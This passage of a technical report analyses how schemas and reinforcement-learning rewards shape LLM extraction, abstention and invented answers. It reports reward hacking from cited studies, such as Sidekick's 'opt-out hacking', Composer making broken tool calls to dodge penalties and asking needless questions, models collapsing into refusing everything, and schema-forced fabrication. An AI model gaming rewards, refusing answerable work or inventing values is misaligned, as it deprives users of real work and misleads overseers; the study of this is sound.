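| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that a schema can cause a model to invent answers. It almost always declined to answer when replying in prose and always used the escape value when the schema had one, but it invented an answer every time the schema required an answer. Haiku's 0% in the last column is less useful than it looks because the model broke the schema in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. Software that expects a record would fail on these answers.

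Most of the open-weight models already invented answers when writing prose, so the schema can't be the main cause of their errors. Usman tested five of them with a decoder that restricted their output to valid JSON and allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null. They used these options only 12 times, all for how controversial the post was, and never for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction. A developer who fine-tunes a small open-weight model therefore can't assume that it will abstain just because the schema allows it.

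Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. A similar instruction in an earlier version of the task had cut invented answers in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction made no difference for GPT-5.5 or three of the open-weight models. Phi-4, another open-weight model, stopped inventing answers and returned null every time, while Opus mostly avoided inventing answers with or without the instruction. This part of the experiment had only ten trials per model.

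A second test used 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment on all 20 tickets, but in the text field for a quotation it wrote each time that none was available. The sentiment field accepted only a fixed list of values, which left no room for such a note. The currency and tax-exempt fields on the invoices have the same restriction, and they also have the highest base rates.

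Some of the answers that Usman counts as invented may be reasonable guesses. GPT-5.5 called a customer "frustrated" when the ticket was high priority and listed three earlier contacts, which is some evidence of frustration. But if a company wants only what the document states, "frustrated" is still wrong, and nothing in the record would mark it as an inference. The study is a preprint by one author and used synthetic inputs, and none of the models had been tuned on per-field credit.

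### Default values for required fields

Another way to handle an unanswerable field is to fill it with an agreed default. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, a benchmark from Apple, test whether models can turn pictures into records that follow a given schema. Their instructions tell the model what to write when it can't extract a required value:

- the schema's own default, if it has one;
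- otherwise, the first value on a fixed list;
- otherwise, a placeholder such as "#" for text, 0 for a number, false for a yes-or-no field and 1 January 1970 for a date.

This keeps every record valid, and a reader can recognize "#" or the 1970 date as a placeholder. But nobody can tell whether a "false" came from the document or from the rule. The first value on a list has the same problem. If the developer lists the currencies as USD, EUR, GBP and CHF, an invoice with no readable currency is recorded in dollars, or in Swiss francs if the list is alphabetical.

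When the gold records follow the same rule, training rewards the default as a correct answer. Suppose 10 of 100 invoices are marked tax exempt, 25 are marked not exempt, and 65 have no marking either way. If the gold value for the unmarked invoices is null, the best constant answer is null, which scores 0.65. If the gold value is "false" by default, always answering "false" scores 0.90. The default therefore raises the reward for answering without reading the invoice, and it gives the model no training signal to distinguish invoices marked not exempt from unmarked ones.

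Feng and colleagues used these rules to generate their training data and instruct their models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that gave −0.1 to invalid JSON and otherwise depended on the share of matching fields. A refusal in prose, like Haiku's in Usman's test, would score −0.1, while a valid record full of placeholders could not score below 0. Reinforcement learning raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from 58.7% to 72.0%, but the share of matching fields rose only from 45.6% to 47.1%. Feng and colleagues don't say how many of the gold values were defaults, so it's unclear whether the model learned to use defaults more often.

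A developer can make the "first value on the list" rule much safer by putting "not_stated" first on every list. The rule would still give the same value to documents that don't contain the information and documents that can't be read.

### Models that stop trying

A developer who makes it easy to decline may get a model that declines too often. Shopify's Sidekick learned to explain why it couldn't help with difficult tasks instead of attempting them, which Shopify calls "opt-out hacking". Shopify doesn't say how these answers earned a reward, but its language-model judges may have given them some credit for being accurate and well written. The same training taught the model to invent IDs and use category values that the schema didn't allow, so a model can learn to decline some tasks and make up answers to others.

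Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a similar problem with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting broken requests as failures. An extraction grader that skipped unparseable records would give a model the same incentive to produce broken output on hard invoices.

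Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. The reward never made it worthwhile to return to editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They couldn't simply score every question zero, because asking is sometimes the right response, as abstaining is on an illegible invoice.

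### A schema and grading table

To avoid both failures, the schema needs a way to record doubt, and the grader must score each kind of answer separately. One option is to give every field a status and a value. The status is "stated", "not_stated" or "cannot_tell", and the value is null unless the status is "stated". This works for numbers and dates as well as lists, and it lets the company distinguish a null from an abstention after training. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a similar design for hospital discharge summaries, in which 17 fields, each with three possible values, record whether and how the summary documents an event.

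The grader has to check that the two entries agree, because schema validation may not. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tests validation on 164 deliberately damaged records. Validation caught all 51 with a deleted required property but missed the other 113, which included emptied fields and broken relations between fields. A record can therefore fit its schema and contain almost no information. The author designed the damage, so these counts don't measure how often validation misses errors in real records.

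Each field in the gold records also needs a status. In the table, *a* is the credit for abstaining, which should be slightly above the field's base rate and below 1.

| Model's output | Document states a value | Document does not state the field | Document has an entry that a person can't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold value | 1 | – | – |
| Any other value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not_stated" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
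| "cannot_tell" | a | a | 1 |
| Missing key, or status and value that disagree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an output that can't be parsed also scores 0 on every field, the model gains nothing by breaking the format. Leaving out a key never scores higher than writing "cannot_tell", even on an invoice without an order number.

If a person could read the invoice, the model earns on average p for its best value, where p is the chance that the value is correct. It earns q for "not_stated", where q is the chance that the document doesn't state the field, and a for "cannot_tell". The model should give the answer with the highest expected credit. For example, a smudge near the top of an invoice might be PO-48213 (50% likely), another number (20%) or a stray mark (30%). If a is 0.60, the model should answer "cannot_tell". If a clearer scan raised the chance of PO-48213 to 80%, it should write the number.

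A model that hasn't read the invoice would also earn more by abstaining on the order number (0.60) than by guessing null (0.55). But a high value of a can make abstaining on every invoice attractive to a model that is still learning. If the model reads only half of the printed order numbers correctly and can't tell which ones, it earns more by abstaining whenever it sees a number. It may then stop extracting the numbers before it has learned to read them.

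The developer can watch for this by tracking how often the model abstains on fields that a person could read, as Cursor monitored Composer's edits. If that rate rises while accuracy on the answered fields stays the same, the model is probably abstaining on fields it could read. The developer could then lower a, but a model that can't read the field would go back to guessing once a fell below the base rate. The developer could also use a low value of a while the model is learning to read and raise it later.

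The last column can't be filled in from a company's old ledger entries, so people have to look at the documents and mark the fields they can't read. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, people checked every field on 169 scanned forms. A developer who can't do this can leave out the column and give *a* for every abstention. Unreadable fields would then have the wrong gold status, but a model that abstained on them would still score higher than one that invented a value.

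The people who prepare the gold records also need a rule for values that a reader could infer. For example, an invoice from Ohio that shows a dollar sign but no currency code may or may not count as stating US dollars. Without a rule, the grader would reward "USD" on some invoices and "not_stated" on others that look the same, and the model would learn to give whichever answer was more common. When systems disagreed about a field on a real document and more than one reading was defensible, Zhang and colleagues treated the schema as the problem and rewrote the field's description until the answers converged.

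## What models learn when wrong answers are penalized and abstention is allowed

If wrong values lose points and abstentions score zero, a model that maximized its expected reward would answer only when its confidence exceeded the break-even point. In experiments, trained models often learn instead to answer nearly every question or to abstain on nearly every one.

### TruthRL's reward of +1, 0 and −1

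In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Because a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *TIAR* that this reward reduced the rate of made-up answers by 19.1%.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward by training two models on 19,200 factual questions from the Natural Questions data set. They compared it with a reward that gives credit only for correct answers and with their own method, KARL. The last column shows the average score per question at a penalty of 1.

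| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct when answering | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% | −0.17 |
| Llama, correct answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 56% | +0.13 |
| Llama, +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75% | +0.23 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 72% | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 34% | −0.22 |
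| Qwen, correct answers only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | 37% | −0.26 |
| Qwen, +1/0/−1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 70% | +0.07 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 52% | +0.02 |

The +1/0/−1 reward made both models far more reliable when they answered, but it also lowered the number of correct answers. Llama seems to have become too cautious, refusing questions where answering would have raised its expected reward. The KARL version of Llama answered 13 more questions in every hundred and got about 60% of that difference right, while under the +1/0/−1 reward, answering is better than abstaining whenever the chance of being correct is above 50%.

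Qwen had the opposite result. The KARL version answered about 33 more questions in every hundred, but correct answers made up only 43% of the increase, so the version that refused 83% of the time earned a higher reward. Refusing most questions can be the best policy for a model that can answer few of them correctly.

### A predicted threshold on grade-school math

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predicted how large a penalty for wrong answers would make a model stop answering. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. At that accuracy, a penalty of 2.34 (0.701 / 0.299) makes answering every problem earn the same as abstaining on every problem.

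They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value. Before training, it abstained on 2% of the held-out problems.

| Penalty | Relative to 2.34 | Break-even confidence | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | a quarter | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | four times | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

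The prediction was roughly right for the model overall, but the model did not apply the break-even rule to individual problems. At the two low penalties, it still answered most problems where its chance of being right was below the break-even confidence. At the highest penalty, it abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

At a penalty of 2.93, just above the predicted threshold, the model kept answering because its accuracy when answering passed 75% within 40 steps, which made answering worthwhile again. At 9.38, accuracy rose only to between 77% and 80%, short of the 90% it needed, and answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving and giving up. At 2.93 the model also abstained somewhat selectively, on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts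 before training and on 1% of the others.

The best evidence for the race comes from a different task, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Claiming that it follows always earns partial credit, even without a proof. Showing that it doesn't follow earns more, but only if a program accepts the model's work. As a control, the researchers replaced the program with a lottery that gave the larger reward at the model's starting success rate, so better work earned nothing extra. In nine pairs of runs, the guaranteed credit had the higher expected reward at first. All nine lottery runs ended with the model almost always taking it, while five of the nine runs with a real check recovered or stayed honest.

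They ran no lottery for abstention and did only one run for each of the two middle penalties in the table. They also subtracted the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the results don't apply directly to standard GRPO.

### How a model drifts into refusing everything

Suppose half of a company's invoices are clear scans and half are blurred, and a model reads the total correctly on 98% of the clear ones and 40% of the blurred ones. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering earns 0.92 on average on a clear invoice and −1.40 on a blurred one. Answering every invoice earns −0.24 on average, abstaining on every invoice earns 0, and answering only the clear ones earns 0.46.

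Training on this reward can still lead to a model that abstains on all of them. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this happens:

1. The model answers each invoice with some probability P. A training step changes the log-odds of answering in proportion to P(1 − P) × m, where m is the average reward for answering that invoice.
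2. If the model could adjust each invoice separately, the log-odds would rise on clear invoices and fall on blurred ones. The model would end up following the break-even rule.
3. In practice, the same weights handle every invoice, so the model has a general tendency to answer. Training adds up the pushes on that tendency, and here −1.40 outweighs 0.92.
4. The tendency to answer therefore falls on all invoices, including the clear ones.
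5. As P approaches 0, so does P(1 − P). The clear invoices still favour answering, but their push becomes too weak to matter.

The average reward rises throughout, from a negative number towards 0, because the model makes fewer mistakes. A developer who watches only the reward would see steady progress and miss the collapse in coverage.

The drift happens only when answering everything loses points on average, as in this example and for the math model at four times the predicted threshold. This condition may be common. Che and colleagues estimate that at least 33 of more than 36 leading models meet it on AA-Omniscience, a public knowledge test with a penalty of 1.

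Their proof covers a simplified model in which one bounded signal determines whether to answer. They also trained a full 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of questions it usually got right and usually got wrong. On 500 easier held-out questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

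In a control that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions caused the collapse on easy ones.

A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed into abstaining just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. By the end, its median probability of answering was back to 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. This was a single run, and few developers would keep training a model for thousands of steps while it abstained on everything.

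### Why the anchor to the original model fails

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model, known as an anchor, should prevent such a collapse. It is a small coefficient β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If v is the current log-odds of answering and v₀ the original log-odds, the anchor pulls the model back with a force of

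β × P(1 − P) × (v₀ − v)

The pull contains the same factor, P(1 − P), as the reward's push. If the original model answers 90% of the time, the pull is 0.55β when P has fallen to 0.5 and only 0.009β when P has fallen to 0.001, because P(1 − P) shrinks much faster than the distance v₀ − v grows.

The anchor's total penalty is also small. For a model that used to answer 90% of the time, the penalty for refusing everything is 2.3β. At β = 0.001, a common setting, that is 0.0023, while refusing everything gains about 0.22 in the invoice example. In the collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model, Che and colleagues measured a reward gradient of 0 and an anchor gradient below one billionth.

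They calculate that the KL divergence would hold the model back if it were measured in the opposite direction, because its pull would not fade. Standard training does not measure it that way.

### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the size of the penalty. Suppose that seven of eight samples abstain and receive 0, and one answers. If the answer is correct and receives 1, its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong and receives −9, its advantage is −2.65, which is the same size.

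When answers are this rare, GRPO therefore trains the model as if the penalty were 1, so the break-even confidence becomes 50% whatever penalty the developer chose. If a value is 60% likely to be right and the penalty is 9, answering earns an average reward of −3.0, so the model should abstain. But GRPO trains it to answer, because the single answer is right more often than wrong.

The change depends on group size because it happens when the model answers less than about once per group. If the model answers more often, the penalty regains some of its effect and lowers the answer rate. On questions between 50% and the intended threshold, Che and colleagues predict that the model settles at about one answer per group. They trained only a small answer-or-abstain component on stored answers, using groups of 64 and 256 samples. The push on rare answers was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

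TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, so this effect does not change its threshold. With a higher penalty, a developer can leave out the division, as Bottman and Oblomkov did. Discarding groups in which every sample has the same reward helped on skewed labels but would not help here. Che and colleagues show that discarding them speeds up the collapse per training step without changing its direction.

### The abstention trap

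Gao and colleagues observed a collapse with the +1/0/−1 reward and call it the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so there were no correct answers to reinforce and every abstention scored above its group's average. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, for example, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73, whatever the size of the penalty.

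These groups outnumbered the other kinds of group that affect abstention, so the model learned to abstain before it had found many correct answers. With batches of 64 questions, it soon abstained on every question, so all the samples in each group earned 0 and learning stopped. With batches of 128 and 256, accuracy still dropped early, but by less.

This fits Che and colleagues' account. Untrained Llama was right on 41% of the questions it answered, below the break-even confidence of 50%, so answering everything lost points on average. Most of the pressure to abstain came from groups with no correct answer, and it carried over to questions the model could answer because the weights are shared.

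### Rewards that depend on difficulty

KARL changes the reward according to whether the model can solve a question. If at least one sample in the group is correct, correct answers receive +1, and wrong answers and abstentions receive −1. If no sample is correct, abstentions receive +1 and wrong answers receive −1.

Gao and colleagues first train with this rule on half of the questions and reward only correct answers on the other half. They then apply the rule to all questions. Llama gave 42.7% correct answers with this full method, compared with 36.0% when the rule applied to every question from the start. Without the second stage, it gave 50.6% correct answers but also 31.4% wrong ones, nearly twice as many as with the full method. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers on all questions, the model completely stopped abstaining. The second stage could not restore abstention because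 there were no sampled abstentions to reinforce.

The rule also lowers the break-even confidence. If seven samples answer independently, each with a 20% chance of being right, at least one is right 79% of the time. An eighth sample with the same 20% confidence then averages −0.58 for abstaining and −0.60 for answering. These are almost equal, so the rule permits guesses that a penalty of 1 would discourage.

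TIAR keeps the +1/0/−1 reward but adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the samples that answered. If one sample is right, three are wrong and four abstain, p̂ is 0.25 and each abstention's advantage rises from 0.38 to 0.88. If three are right, one is wrong and four abstain, the advantage falls from −0.38 to −0.88.

Pan and colleagues add this term after dividing by the standard deviation. Putting it in the reward itself would raise the group's average on hard questions and so weaken the signal for the few correct answers. When they tried that, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the plain reward.

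The gains from TIAR are small. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions for 20 steps, with one run per setting. With TIAR, the F1 score for correct abstention was higher than with the plain reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the plain reward. In the abstract, they claim the best F1 scores in five of six categories, but in the results section they name only one category for Llama and two for Qwen. The model did much worse with a weight of 0.3 on the extra term than with a weight of 0 or 1, which suggests that the outcome is sensitive to the weight or partly due to chance.

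### Changing the penalty during training

A developer can also start with a mild penalty and raise it later. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a reward that makes honest work clearly worthwhile, then tightening it once the model succeeds often enough for honest work to be worthwhile under the stricter reward. They tested this on the harder version of the rule-following task, with three runs for each approach. Models trained on the strict reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest answers and ended at 20% to 47%. Models that started with the milder reward never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%.

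This schedule was not tested on abstention, but the math results suggest how far it could raise the penalty. By step 60 with the mildest penalty, 79% of the model's answers were correct. The developer could then raise the penalty to about 3.8, the odds of a correct answer at that accuracy, but a penalty of 9.38 would probably still make the model refuse everything.

The mild phase must leave some abstentions, which it did not do in Gao and colleagues' test. If each sample has a 2% chance of being an abstention, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one for later training to reinforce.

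### Reporting confidence and abstaining later

Instead of letting the model abstain during training, a developer can require an answer to every question together with a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. Che and colleagues score the confidence with the Brier rule,

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. The push on c is proportional to the gap between c and that chance, so it does not fade as the model becomes more cautious. After training, software removes every answer with a confidence below the threshold.

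Under the Brier rule alone, a model can raise its score by deliberately getting hard questions wrong. A model that is right 40% of the time and honestly reports a confidence of 0.4 scores 0.76 on average, while one that always answers wrongly and reports a confidence of 0 scores 1. Che and colleagues fix this by adding a reward for correct answers with a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the honest model averages 1.56 and the deliberately wrong one still scores 1.

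In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. A small added component estimated the model's confidence from its internal state after it read the question, so the model did not write its confidence as text. Written confidence may work less well. Che and colleagues cite evidence that it reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

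A company could then set one threshold for payments and another for spending reports without retraining the model. It may not need to train the model to abstain. Che and colleagues argue that any method avoids the collapse if the model has to answer during training and learns its confidence separately. The company could tune the model for accuracy, compare its confidence with its accuracy on held-out invoices, and choose the threshold.

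### From one answer to many fields

These experiments all trained models to give one answer per prompt. When one reward covers a whole record instead, the other fields change the effective penalty. Suppose again that one sample in eight fills in a field and seven abstain, with a penalty of 9 for a wrong value. The table shows how the result changes as the total score of the other fields varies more within the group, assuming that variation is unrelated to this field.

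| Standard deviation of the other fields' total | Effective penalty | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 5 | 7.8 | 89% |

Variation in the other fields' scores keeps the division from cancelling the penalty completely. But as the model learns those fields, their scores vary less, and the effective penalty falls towards 1. The break-even confidence for a hard field could therefore drop during training even if the developer changes nothing.

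The math results also suggest an upper limit for each field's penalty. The penalty must exceed the odds of the common value for a blind guess to score worse on average than abstaining, but it should stay below the odds of the model's own accuracy on that field so that the model keeps answering. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Field | Penalty that stops blind guessing | Model's accuracy before training | Penalty at which answering stops paying |
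|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | above 5.7 | 98% | 49 |
| Payment terms | above 2.3 | 95% | 19 |
| Tax exempt | above 9 | 92% | 11.5 |
| Order number | above 1.2 | 80% | 4 |

If the model reads only 80% of currencies correctly, the upper limit on the penalty falls to 4. Any penalty that stops blind guessing would then also push the model to abstain on every invoice, unless its reading improves quickly enough. Developers should therefore measure accuracy on each field before choosing penalties, and may need to improve a weak field first.

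A single penalty for all fields is riskier. With a penalty of 12, answering earns an average of 0.74 for the currency, 0.35 for the payment terms, −0.04 for the tax field and −1.60 for the order number, for a total of −0.55. If the model has a general tendency to write "cannot_tell", losses on the order number could lead it to abstain on the currency too. None of the four studies measured how far abstaining in one field carries over to others.

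### Repairs and base-rate guessing

Some of the repairs work less well on fields that are easy to guess. A first phase with a mild penalty for wrong answers helped on mathematics because the model answered more often and improved with practice. But a model that writes USD without reading the invoice earns credit on 85% of invoices, and practice at guessing can't raise that rate, so a mild phase could strengthen the guessing habit.

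KARL's test of whether the model can solve a question has the same weakness. If an invoice is in dollars but its currency is illegible, a single sample that guesses USD makes the field count as solvable, and every abstention then loses a point. If the other samples all write USD, abstaining earns −0.70 on average and writing USD earns +0.70.

Good calibration doesn't show that a model is reading rather than guessing either. If 85% of invoices are in USD, a model that writes USD with a confidence of 0.85 on every invoice is perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 95% would send every currency field to a clerk, which is safe but no better than leaving the field out of the schema. The developer can detect this guessing by checking whether the confidence varies between clear and illegible invoices.

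Null is also a problem because it is the right answer on many invoices and lets the model avoid extracting a value on the rest. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar case with computer programs. The model earned a small guaranteed reward for calling any program correct, and a larger one for calling it buggy and giving an input that made it fail. In one run, looking for bugs earned 1.25 times as much on average as always answering "correct". Even so, the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell from 66% to 1% after 20 steps, and had recovered only to 39% after 100.

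The correct programs in the training data caused the early fall, because each one reinforced the answer "correct" and this carried over to buggy programs. When the researchers trained on buggy programs alone, the fall disappeared, but after 30 steps the model labeled every correct program buggy. Making the average reward for finding bugs three times the reward for the sure answer also avoided the fall, but the model then recognized only 45% of correct programs, down from 80%.

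A grader that gives partial credit for any null creates the same incentives for the order number. Invoices without a number would reinforce null, and the model could stop looking for numbers on other invoices even if reading them earned more credit. Giving no credit for a false null removes the guaranteed credit, but invoices without a number would still push the model towards null early in training. The developer should therefore track accuracy separately on invoices with and without an order number from the first training steps.
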